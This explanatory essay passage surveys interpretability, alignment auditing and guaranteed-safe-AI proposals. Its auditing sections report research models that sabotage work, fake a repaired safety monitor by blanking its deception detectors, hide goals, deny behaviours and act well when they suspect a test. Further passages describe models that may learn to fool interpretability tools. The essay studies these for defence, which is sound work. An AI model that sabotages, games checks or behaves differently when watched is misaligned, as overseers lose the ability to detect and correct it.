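ARC's programme does not require a human to be able to judge each step. It still needs an explanation of the model's behaviour that is roughly no longer than the model, and a practical way to find it. If a network made the radiologist's verdict, there might be an explanation of how its weights produce accurate verdicts, even though no argument that a student could follow would lead from the X-ray to the verdict.

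ARC would also accept an explanation that contains claims nobody can confirm, as long as the algorithm that produced it provably leads to accurate estimates on average across training runs. People would then trust the algorithm without checking the explanation itself.

When a reader of *Returning to ARC* asked about chess programs, Christiano described what developers would get from an explanation that no human needs to understand. It wouldn't teach anyone chess or contain the words "the model isn't trying", but the estimated chance of winning would be lower in games where the model wasn't trying. Similarly, developers could estimate how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and that probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over. The estimate wouldn't help if the takeover left no evidence that an investigation could find.

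## Auditing a model through its internals

ARC would let an algorithm use an explanation that nobody can read, but other interpretability researchers want people to read what they find inside a network. Some hope to understand everything a model computes, while others look for particular facts, such as whether a model is hiding a goal from its developers.

Understanding a model completely requires that people be able to follow nearly all of its knowledge piece by piece. The factored cognition hypothesis is weaker, since it covers only a substantial part of that knowledge. Finding a hidden goal requires only that people be able to read the facts about that goal, even if they don't understand the rest of the network.

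### A program the size of the Linux kernel

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI, believed that full understanding was possible. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 account by Hubinger, he compared the work to decompiling, which turns a finished program back into code that a programmer can read. He thought the code recovered from a network might be as long as the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but that people could understand it and it could replace the network with no loss of accuracy.

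Hardly anyone could read all of the Linux kernel's tens of millions of lines, but a programmer can open a single function and work out what it does. Olah's picture therefore resembles the factored cognition hypothesis, in that people can understand each part even though the whole is too long to read. His intuition was that networks learn meaningful features, and that people could inspect every neuron with enough effort.

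Olah also had a theory about how interpretability would change as models improved. Very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent full concepts and form muddled ones instead. Stronger models have clearer concepts again. Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet, for example. He expected this trend to continue up to about human level, after which models' concepts would stay clear but become alien to people. Hubinger thought this last decline might only apply to unaided humans, and that a person helped by amplification might keep up. That would require the alien concepts to break down into pieces that people can follow.

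Microscope AI, the proposal to study a trained network and use its knowledge without letting it act, depends most heavily on Olah's picture. Olah's example was Google Translate, which most people want for its translations. A microscope would give them everything the system has learned about languages. This avoids the dangers of an AI system that acts on its own, but people can then use only the knowledge they can read from the network. If the readable part of a protein-folding model left out whatever makes its predictions accurate, people would learn little from it. Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with systems that act. Hubinger thought that developers with very good tools and a long lead might still be able to rely on microscopes for some time.

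Readable code can also show how a model reaches a verdict without justifying it. Suppose someone decompiles a network that reads chest X-rays and finds that it multiplies the blur of a patch's edge by 0.37, adds 0.12 times the patch's size, and reports danger if the total is above 1. A student could follow every step and still not know why the first number is 0.37, because the reason lies in thousands of old films. Reading the code would be valuable, since it would reveal whether the network ignored the lungs and looked at the hospital's label in the corner, but the student would have to take the numbers on trust. Olah's picture thus requires less than a locally checkable justification of each verdict. However, it also requires the decompiled code to mirror how the model reached its answer, which a justification need not do.

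### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the hope behind this work as an explicit conjecture. They compare a machine's concepts with those humans understand. Some machine concepts are new to people, who could still learn them with effort or a good explanation. Others may be alien concepts, which affect the model's behavior but which nobody can translate into human terms.

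According to the strong version of the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems. According to the weak version, they can understand only most of the important behaviour. People may use notes, tools and as much time as they need, so the principle puts no limit on the length of an explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the principle a precondition for the success of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to explain how a network's parts produce its behaviour. They think researchers in the field should consider working on something else if even the weak version is disproved. But they offer no argument that the principle is true, and they leave it to others to define which systems it covers and what "most" of a model's behaviour means.

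They also require that an explanation match the network's intermediate steps, not just predict its outputs. For example, one program might multiply 7 by 8 by adding 7 eight times, and another by looking up the answer in a table. Both programs always give the same answer, but a description of how one works would be a false explanation of the other. As in ARC's work, this requirement guards against a model that behaves well only during tests.

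How closely the steps have to match depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying that a network can be interpreted only "at a given scale of precision". A rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, but guaranteeing that the model is safe would need a much more precise one. The most precise possible explanation would include a lot of noise.

### How precise would an explanation have to be?

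Sceptics doubt that an explanation of a model can be precise enough for safety and still simple enough to use. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written discussion among researchers, examines this using a common test. Researchers replace one part of a network with code that implements their explanation of it, then measure how much of the model's performance remains.

In an invented example of this test, a language model has a loss of 3.00. When researchers replace one part's output with its average, the loss rises to 3.10. When they instead replace it with the output of code based on their explanation, the loss is 3.08. The explanation has avoided 0.02 of the 0.10 increase, or 20%.

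Even famous findings can score low on this test. Induction heads are parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "Marie Curie" appeared earlier in a text, they help the model predict "Curie" after the next "Marie". A strict version of this explanation recovers an estimated 10% to 20% of the loss, according to the discussion. Researchers did better with a part of GPT-2 Small that stops the model from repeating words it has already seen. A loose description recovered 77%, but a more specific one recovered only 30% to 40%.

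One participant argued that explaining a large language model well enough for safety would mean accounting for about 99% of its performance. Much of a model's measured performance comes from simple things like grammar, which GPT-2 Small can already handle. The participant measured performance against a baseline model that knows only how common words or pairs of words are, and roughly calculated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. If so, researchers could explain 90% of GPT-4's performance and miss everything that made it more dangerous than its predecessors.

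An explanation that accurate might be too complicated to understand. Another participant expected models to consist largely of boring heuristics that interact in strange ways, and thought that explaining anything like 99% of their performance would be extraordinary. Several neurons, for instance, seem to detect French text, but they presumably don't all do the same thing, so an accurate description has to say how each one differs. With enough such corrections, the description could become as long as the network and no easier to understand. ARC ran into this problem with tiny networks, more or less explaining one with 32 parameters but not one with 432.

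Olah expected the code to be enormous, so length alone doesn't refute him. The objection is more serious if the parts can't be understood separately. A hundred independent heuristics would need a hundred descriptions, but if each one changed the effect of every other, there would also be 4,950 pairs to consider. Someone who read the heuristics one at a time would then not know what any of them did in practice.

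Defenders of the field replied that the difference between a weak and a strong model may lie in a few places, which researchers might be able to explain without explaining everything else. They also argued that the test may be unfair, because replacing one part puts the rest of the network in conditions it never met in training. A sceptic answered that a poor score could just as well mean that the explanation was wrong. One defender conceded that listing all of a model's features to rule out a deceptive one would probably need a standard of about 99.9%. The figures are rough and the models are now several years old, but the exchange still shows why searching for one particular fact is more realistic than explaining a model fully.

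### Looking for one hidden goal

A model can't act on a secret without representing it somewhere. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) concludes from this that researchers with access to a model's internals should be able to extract the secret. In one of its tests, a model refuses to reveal that the user is a woman, but its internal activity during the refusal strongly indicates "female".

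Olah's team at OpenAI had earlier proposed measuring progress with an auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it classifies any picture of both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher has to find out what changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the network's mistakes.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a goal and keep it secret, then challenged four teams of researchers to discover the goal. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (2026).

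People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same challenge to AI agents, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes. An agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, a single agent found the goal 13% of the time. Agents often became fixated on an early idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and the training data search were key to finding the goal. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, so it may do worse on a model it has never seen.

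In one audit, an agent used interpretability to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then tested the model and found that it did. The hypothesis came from the model's internals, but anyone could confirm it by reading a conversation. A hidden behaviour discovered this way has a short justification that people can check without understanding the network. The interpretability tool doesn't have to be very reliable, as long as someone tests the hypotheses it produces.

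### Fifty-six models with something to hide

One hidden goal is a small sample, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each hide one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalties and quiet opposition to AI regulation. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, using either example conversations or invented documents. They then trained each model to deny its behaviour, using one of two methods, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. Without this denial training, the models taught from documents confessed about 51% of the time when asked. The more effective denial method reduced this to about 2%.

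An AI agent investigated each model, kept a log of what it found, and ended by making up to ten guesses. The agent succeeded if a second model judged any of the guesses to be right. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 sets of tools and tested each model with each set 16 times, for 11,648 audits in all.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in about 37% of audits. The best tools used another model to write a wide range of prompts and showed the agent all the replies, which raised the success rate above 50% without looking inside the audited model. Tools that read the internals helped mainly with models that were already easier to audit.

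The best of the internal tools was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations (its internal numbers as it processes a text). It is a working example of the kind of reporter that *Eliciting latent knowledge* described. In one group of models, the oracle raised the success rate for detecting opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%, but its answers were sometimes too vague or unreliable to help. *Activation Oracles* (2025) had already shown that such oracles uncovered secrets better than earlier interpretability tools. In a test based on the game Taboo, they found the secret word 21% of the time, versus 4% for the best earlier tool.

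Two of the AuditBench cases show when looking inside a model is useful. The model that opposed AI regulation revealed this only in discussions of policy, and the agent never found it by chatting with one version of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave the agent a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that ideally each stand for one concept. The features most active across 50 generic prompts included clusters about AI governance and regulatory frameworks. The agent guessed that the model had unusual opinions about regulation and confirmed this with targeted questions.

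Another model gave gushing feedback to users who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An agent that doesn't mention Anthropic wouldn't see this behaviour. But when a tool had the model write messages a user might send, the user in some of them was a researcher at Anthropic. The agent sent these messages back to the model, saw the praise, and identified the behaviour from the outputs alone.

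The agent often failed to use good evidence. Some tools reliably produced signs of the hidden behaviour in separate tests, but made little difference to the agent's success. The agent might use a good tool five or ten times and then go back to chatting. It followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and took it for an accident. The necessary facts were readable in these cases, but the agent couldn't tell which readings to rely on.

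### When an audit finds nothing

A successful audit ends with behaviour that anyone can observe. If an audit finds nothing, the model may have no hidden goal, or the auditors may have missed one.

Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their model has a hidden goal. Their audit finds half of all such goals and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls only to about 5%. Four clean audits would lower it to 0.7%, but only if each audit had an independent 50% chance of finding the goal. AuditBench suggests that this is often untrue, because the agent found some behaviours easily with chat alone and never found others. If one audit can't find a behaviour, many more audits may well miss it too.

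In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested how much Anthropic's own audits would catch. They prepared five models and trained three of them to sabotage work at Anthropic. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs had two hours to study the results. This audit relied on the models' behaviour and written reasoning rather than their activations. In one conversation, a model was supposed to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It made the functions that detect deception return empty results and reported that the monitor was fixed.

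The researcher classified all five models correctly, but the agent's summary and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had judged almost all individual conversations correctly but lost the evidence when it combined thousands of them, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the missing evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Amplification also risks losing evidence this way, since it relies on combining correct judgements about small pieces. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result doesn't show that the audit would catch a model that hid its sabotage.

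In all of these experiments, researchers had implanted the behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that the results can vary significantly with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds implanted behaviours will also find natural ones. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a model's weights before and after the extra training that implants a behaviour, and finds that a single dominant direction of change captures much of the behaviour. An auditor who has both versions can use that direction to isolate the behaviour, but a goal that developed gradually over the whole of training might leave no such trace.

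### How much of a model can people read?

No single figure captures how much of a model is readable, because different tools measure different things. The tests of induction heads measure how much performance an explanation preserves. A sparse autoencoder can instead be scored by how closely its features add up to the original activations. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, this method assumes that only a few features are active at a time and that they combine by addition. A concept that the network stores in some other way would count as unexplained even if people could easily understand it.

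*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) measured how much of a model's internal activity is ready to be put into words. It introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens calculates how much a small change in the activations would raise the chance of the model saying that word, now or later. The calculation averages over 1,000 texts, so it identifies what the model is generally disposed to say, not just what it is about to say in one text. Applied to a particular moment, the lens gives a short list of words.

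Gurnee and colleagues found that at most 25 such words at a time never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. For the model's representation of a single concept, the median share was 6% to 7%.

This small part has a large effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced soccer with rugby in the activations, the model answered "rugby". They then split the model's representations of various concepts into the part the lens could read and the rest, and made similar swaps with each. Swapping the readable part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the rest, even though they had scaled both changes to the same size.

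So the figure of 6% to 7% measures variance, not the share of a model's knowledge that people can access. Variance is based on squared sizes, so a part with 6.5% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole. More importantly, some of the remaining 93% may be readable with other tools, which researchers have used to read network activity that tracks things like parts of speech or the length of a line. Anthropic says that most of what a language model does, such as speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the part that the lens can read. When researchers blocked that part, the model still conversed normally but did much worse at complex reasoning.

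This fits loosely with Barnes and Christiano's distinction between reasoning step by step and generalising from data. The steps of a model's reasoning seem to pass through the part of its internals that it can put into words, while much of what it learned as habit doesn't. But the experiments don't test whether the steps form a justification that a human could check.

The lens can also miss facts that the model is using. In one experiment, the model read a passage and correctly predicted a past-tense verb as the next word, but the word "past" never appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked when the events took place, "past" did appear as the model read the same passage. The model used the information about tense both times, but an auditor with this lens would have seen it only after asking about the timing of the events.

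Gurnee and colleagues have nevertheless found the lens useful in audits. It showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" when nothing in a model's output suggested them. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" when a model seemed to recognise a test, and removing those representations sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. This partly addresses the problem of models that pass audits by behaving well only when tested. However, the readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise, and the basic version of the lens can detect only concepts that correspond to a single token in the model's vocabulary. The lens therefore provides no evidence about how many concepts a model has that humans have no word for.

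In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that appeared to go beyond human knowledge of chess. They gave four top grandmasters positions chosen to illustrate these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

This is encouraging for the weak version of explanatory optimism, because people learned something from a network that no human had taught it. It is weaker evidence for step-by-step checking. A grandmaster who improves by studying examples may be learning as a radiologist does, without gaining an argument that could convince a beginner. The study also tested only the concepts its method had extracted, on four of the best players in the world. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge they could learn, or whether an amateur could learn any of it.

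All these methods leave part of the model unexplained. That part may be noise, ordinary concepts that the tool isn't built to detect, or damage caused by the test, but it may also contain alien concepts or a hidden goal. We can't tell which from its size, so its size is poor evidence of whether a network is incomprehensible or safe. For example, if a hidden goal affected one conversation in 10,000, an explanation could account for the other 99.99% and miss the goal completely.

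### When the model writes its reasoning down

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If people can follow it, the model itself has supplied a locally checkable justification, and nobody needs to look at its activations. People can use this justification to check the answer even if it doesn't describe how the model reached it. But an auditor wants to know why the model did something, and a sound argument that played no part in the decision would be misleading.

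A model's written reasoning can reveal things that its behaviour doesn't. In an example from Treutlein and colleagues, someone pressed one of the saboteurs to release an AI model without authorisation. The saboteur wrote that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, but that the request might be a test, in which case refusing would build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It then checked the company's rules and refused, so anyone who saw only the refusal would have thought it was behaving perfectly.

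That saboteur was not trained to hide its intentions. Models can also do some reasoning without writing it down. Gurnee and colleagues told a model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The copied text contained no trace of the calculation, but the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". This shows that a chain of thought can look clean and still leave something out, although a plan for sabotage is much longer than this calculation and may take too many steps for a model to complete silently.

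Training may make this worse. Olah and his co-authors warned that if developers reward a model for looking good when examined with an interpretability tool, the model may learn to make the tool give misleading results. The same could happen with written reasoning. If developers penalise every mention of sabotage, the model may stop planning sabotage, or it may only stop writing about it.

Written reasoning could also become harder to follow from one model to the next. An auditor looking for a hidden goal would then have less evidence, and would have to rely more on the model's behaviour and activations. The newer model might still be able to give a good, checkable argument for its answers when asked for one.

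## Verified world models

Audits and written reasoning both require people to learn something about how a model reaches its decisions. Guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals named in 2024, allows the AI system itself to stay opaque. People instead need good reason to trust a world model, which is a representation of how the world behaves. A program then checks a proof that the system's actions are safe in the world as the world model describes it. No human has to read the proof, so it can be any length.

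### Model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three parts that these proposals share:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what its makers are unsure about.
- The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

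The guarantee may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, a proven upper limit on the chance of a violation, or an estimate of that limit which approaches the true value as computing time grows. It can cover one proposed action or a whole policy, which is the rule the system uses to choose all its actions.

Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because tests can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

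### A certificate for a power grid

Suppose an operator wants a neural network to keep a power grid's frequency close to 50 Hz by adjusting the supply once a second. The frequency rises when power stations supply more electricity than people use and falls when they supply less, and a large deviation can cause a blackout. A very simplified version of this task, with invented numbers, shows how the three parts fit together.

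The world model is a single equation. Let *x* be the deviation from 50 Hz, *u* the network's correction, and *d* the effect of unexpected changes in supply and demand:

next *x* = *x* + *u* + *d*, where *d* is at most 0.1 Hz in either direction.

The specification requires *x* to stay within 0.5 Hz of zero at all times.

The certificate is a narrower range, from −0.4 to 0.4 Hz, that the deviation can never leave once inside. To prove this, the verifier must show that whenever the deviation is at most 0.4 Hz, the network's correction reduces it to at most 0.3 Hz. The largest possible disturbance can then raise it to at most 0.4 Hz. The deviation is therefore still inside the range a second later, and by the same argument it stays there every second after that.

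There are infinitely many deviations between −0.4 and 0.4 Hz, but the verifier can divide them into 800 intervals, each 0.001 Hz wide. For each interval, it calculates the smallest and largest corrections the network could make and confirms that both are good enough. This check doesn't require anyone to know why the network makes the corrections it does.

A real grid has many more quantities to track. With three instead of one, the same method would need 800³ (512 million) cells. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann says a direct proof for a neural network that controls a grid may be infeasible. She suggests using neural certificates. One kind is a learned version of a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as a system settles down, like the energy of a swinging pendulum. If the verifier can show that the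 quantity keeps falling, the grid is stable. Such a function is hard to find but much easier to check, so an AI system can search for one and a small, trusted program can check it.

### The premises people have to judge

Suppose a large power station fails and the frequency shifts by 0.3 Hz in one second. A deviation that the network had reduced to 0.3 Hz becomes 0.6 Hz, which violates the specification. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that *d* never exceeds 0.1 Hz. The specification may also leave something out. This one would allow the network to steady the frequency by cutting off power to a hospital.

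Checking the steps is easier here than in debate, because a proof checker goes through every line. The model therefore doesn't have to be good at finding errors, and the judge can tell when to rely on the proof, but neither advantage extends to the premises. Ammann says that as proofs get larger, trust concentrates in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that people have to audit these carefully. For the grid, someone has to decide, probably from years of records, whether 0.1 Hz is a realistic limit.

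How much people have to read depends on how ambitious the design is. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | What people would have to understand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the system's design | Nothing |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | Nothing |
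| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models | The human-made models that serve as tests |
| 3 | One or more causal models that experts audit in full | Every part of the models |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics | The laws, and what the model's terms refer to |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification |

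Level 3 requires readable models most directly. At level 2, people test whether the learned system gives enough credence to models that scientists have already written. This is much less work, but it provides little evidence about knowledge beyond existing science, where supervisors most need help.

Specifications have eight levels:

| Level | Specification | What people would have to understand |
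|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | The intuitions of a group of human judges | The behaviour they are judging |
| 2 | Ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets | The text, but not how the system applies it |
| 3 | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | All of it |
| 4 | Logic at the top, with neural components that link human concepts to physical states | The logic, but not the components |
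| 5 | Parts that AI systems write and people audit | All of it |
| 6 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety properties | All of it |
| 7 | Everything people might want in every context | Presumably more than anyone could read |

At Level 4, an otherwise readable design can again include an unreadable part. For example, a logical rule might require that no hospital lose power, while a neural component decides what counts as a hospital with power. If that component learned from human labels, it could be a human simulator, detecting only whether a hospital would look powered to a person.

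The verifier's scale runs from 0 to 10. Level 0 provides no quantitative guarantee, and levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough tests. Levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever. Level 8 adds a measure of how much remains untested after a limited time, and level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the chance of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. Only level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because a proof checker can consist of a few hundred lines of human-written code. People then have to understand that code, but not the proof or the AI system.

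### Mathematics checked by machine

AI-written mathematics is the clearest example of long justifications that machines check and people mostly don't read. Much of this work uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had been open for at least ten years. The manuscript was 249 pages long, and Quartz (2026) reported that the accompanying Lean files contained no "sorry", the word that marks a step without a proof.

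A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an internal model. Each result took, on average, as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

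OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Lean would reject a step that depended on such an error, but it can check only what someone has translated into its language. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version, which make up more than half of the total, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

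A Lean proof can also certify something other than what people think it does. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, with a Lean proof. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). They found that Lean had proved only a weaker version of one estimate in OpenAI's paper. As an invented example, the paper might say that a quantity stays below 5 while the Lean proof shows only that it stays below 7. If the rest of the Lean proof works with 7, its conclusion is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that the written argument is correct.

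Hansen thinks the Lean code does describe a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true therefore has to check that Lean's final statement and the definitions it uses match what mathematicians mean, while a reader who wants to learn from the paper has to compare every lemma. The first task can be fairly small. Kallel and El Louadi, cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, examined another release of AI-written results and found that the statements a human must audit make up a small fraction of the proof.

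These results support part of the plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which relied on AI systems to take over the expert work of writing formal proofs. OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to develop the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. This shows that a justification too long for any human to read can be checked quickly in practice.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for verification, though, because proofs don't depend on measurements. The definitions determine what is true, so a valid proof is conclusive once the statement is right. The 0.1 Hz limit for the grid, by contrast, is a generalisation from records and may not hold next winter. A radiologist's sense that a grey patch is worrying is also a generalisation from past cases. Someone could write that judgement in Lean as an axiom, but Lean would then accept every conclusion that follows from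 it, even if the radiologist was wrong.

The released results are also only the ones for which the model found a proof, so they don't show how often an AI system knows something that has no proof, even within mathematics. For instance, a model may be good at judging which approach to a problem will work, but its final proof wouldn't justify that judgment.

### Writing the world in a formal language

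David "davidad" Dalrymple started the ARIA programme to make world models and specifications practical to write. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* described the first part of his plan as a language and platform for maintaining formal world models and specifications and for checking proof certificates. The original plan also had a "gatekeeper", a system that would let a powerful AI act only if the verifier approved.

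Engineers already have many modelling languages, and might describe a power grid's frequency with differential equations, equipment failures with probabilities, and switches with a list of possible states. Ammann wants a common foundation that can combine all of these with neural networks in one model. She compares it to the relational model of data, the 1970 idea behind the SQL database language. In the system she describes, AI agents would write and revise large models, so people wouldn't have to write every line. The database would store a theorem only if it came with a valid proof.

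People would decide what the models should contain. For example, an experienced grid operator might mention that demand jumps at half-time in a big football match. An AI agent could turn this into a formal rule that disturbances may reach 0.2 Hz in the five minutes after the whistle. It might then ask what happens if two matches reach half-time together, and the operator would correct the rule. Ammann wants tools that help people express such knowledge, even when it is tacit or incomplete, and that look for edge cases and hidden assumptions.

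This would work well for the football rule, which the operator can state once asked. It would work less well for an engineer who can tell from a transformer's hum that it is about to fail. Her warning, like the radiologist's verdict, could enter the model only with a record of how often she is right.

AI systems could also write more of the world model themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write probabilistic programs, which include chance events. These programs might be readable by default if the language models learned from human-written code. Dalrymple and colleagues think the main difficulty is making the programs predict accurately.

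### Keeping many theories

Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls his different approach Scientist AI. The system estimates P(*T* | *D*), the probability of each theory *T* that could explain its data *D*, instead of relying on one agreed world model.

The advantage is that an unlikely theory can still raise the risk estimate if it predicts a disaster. Suppose a grid operator plans to cut electricity prices at midnight. Under one theory, which has a probability of 90%, demand depends mainly on the weather, and the plan has a 0.01% chance of causing a blackout. Under another, which has a probability of 10%, thousands of electric cars will start charging at once, and the chance of a blackout is 5%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.5%. A system that used only the most likely theory would report a risk about 50 times smaller.

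Nobody can calculate this distribution exactly for realistic problems, so neural networks would have to approximate it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with larger networks and longer training, but this doesn't guarantee its accuracy after any particular amount of training. The result also depends on how likely each theory seemed before the data, which raises the same doubts about priors as imitative generalisation.

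In this design, people have to understand the variables but don't have to read every theory. The operator's question about blackouts gets a useful answer only if the theories contain something that means "blackout", so that there is no ontology mismatch on that point. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that a system can translate into ordinary language and back with very little error. Such a translation would be good evidence that the text preserves the theory's content, but weaker evidence that people could understand it, since two neural networks might agree on a use of words that people don't share.

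LawZero, the organisation where Bengio is developing Scientist AI, starts from the principle that a system can understand the world without preferring one outcome to another. If such a system is possible, it would have no goal that it could advance by giving people a false but reassuring theory. But its lack of preferences wouldn't make its knowledge readable to humans.

### Can a readable model be good enough?

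Some of what AI systems know may never fit into a model that people can read. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good reply for cases where the world is simpler than the skill of acting in it. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is far more complicated, so people could read the rules and leave the playing to an opaque network. The grid controller works this way. It uses its learned skill to choose corrections, and the proof doesn't depend on how it acquired that skill.

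In medicine, the hard part is often modelling the world. Dalrymple and colleagues list an AI system for diagnosis as one application, and it would need a model of the human body. That model would have to contain what a radiologist knows about which grey patches turn out to be cancer. Starting from physics wouldn't avoid the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physical laws alone.

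A readable model may also be too weak to compete with an unreadable one, and human behaviour is the hardest case. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of it could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself be a generally intelligent AI system. They suggest having the model list everything people might do, without assigning probabilities, and having the verifier check that the system is safe in every case. This keeps the model readable but makes it more conservative. If the grid model has to allow disturbances of 0.3 Hz instead of 0.1 Hz, a controller must be able to bring a deviation of 0.5 Hz down to 0.2 Hz in one second. That is three times the correction the earlier certificate required, so the operator would need roughly three times as much reserve power.

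The extra cost might be acceptable for a grid or a nuclear plant. Dalrymple and colleagues expect most of it to come at the start, since developers could reuse a specification and the verification methods for each new system. They also allow designs that combine precise models of equipment with looser models of people. But a readable model can leave out a danger that the AI system knows about, and the guarantee would then not cover that danger. The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification, preferably with some margin for caution, so people would have to know which effects are relevant. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand over to a simpler backup controller when they differ. This would help with a gradual change in electricity demand, but the monitor might react too late to a sudden, irreversible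 change.

Some critics doubt that anyone could model complex physical and social systems precisely enough for a guarantee to mean much. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n* that the system stays safe. Suppose ε is one in a million for the grid, where each step takes a second:

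| Length of the guarantee | Steps | Minimum probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 3,600 | 99.6% |
| One day | 86,400 | 91.7% |
| One year | 31,536,000 | Practically zero |

Short guarantees are therefore much easier to get, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting a system run for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. But ε is hard to know. Estimating it from past records requires assuming that the future will resemble them, but a powerful AI system may change how people behave.

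They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that work, which it couldn't do in a world too chaotic to predict. So if AI can be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a strong argument that such models can exist, but not that people could read them. The AI system's own predictive network would count as such a model, and it may be as opaque as the one in the SmartVault.

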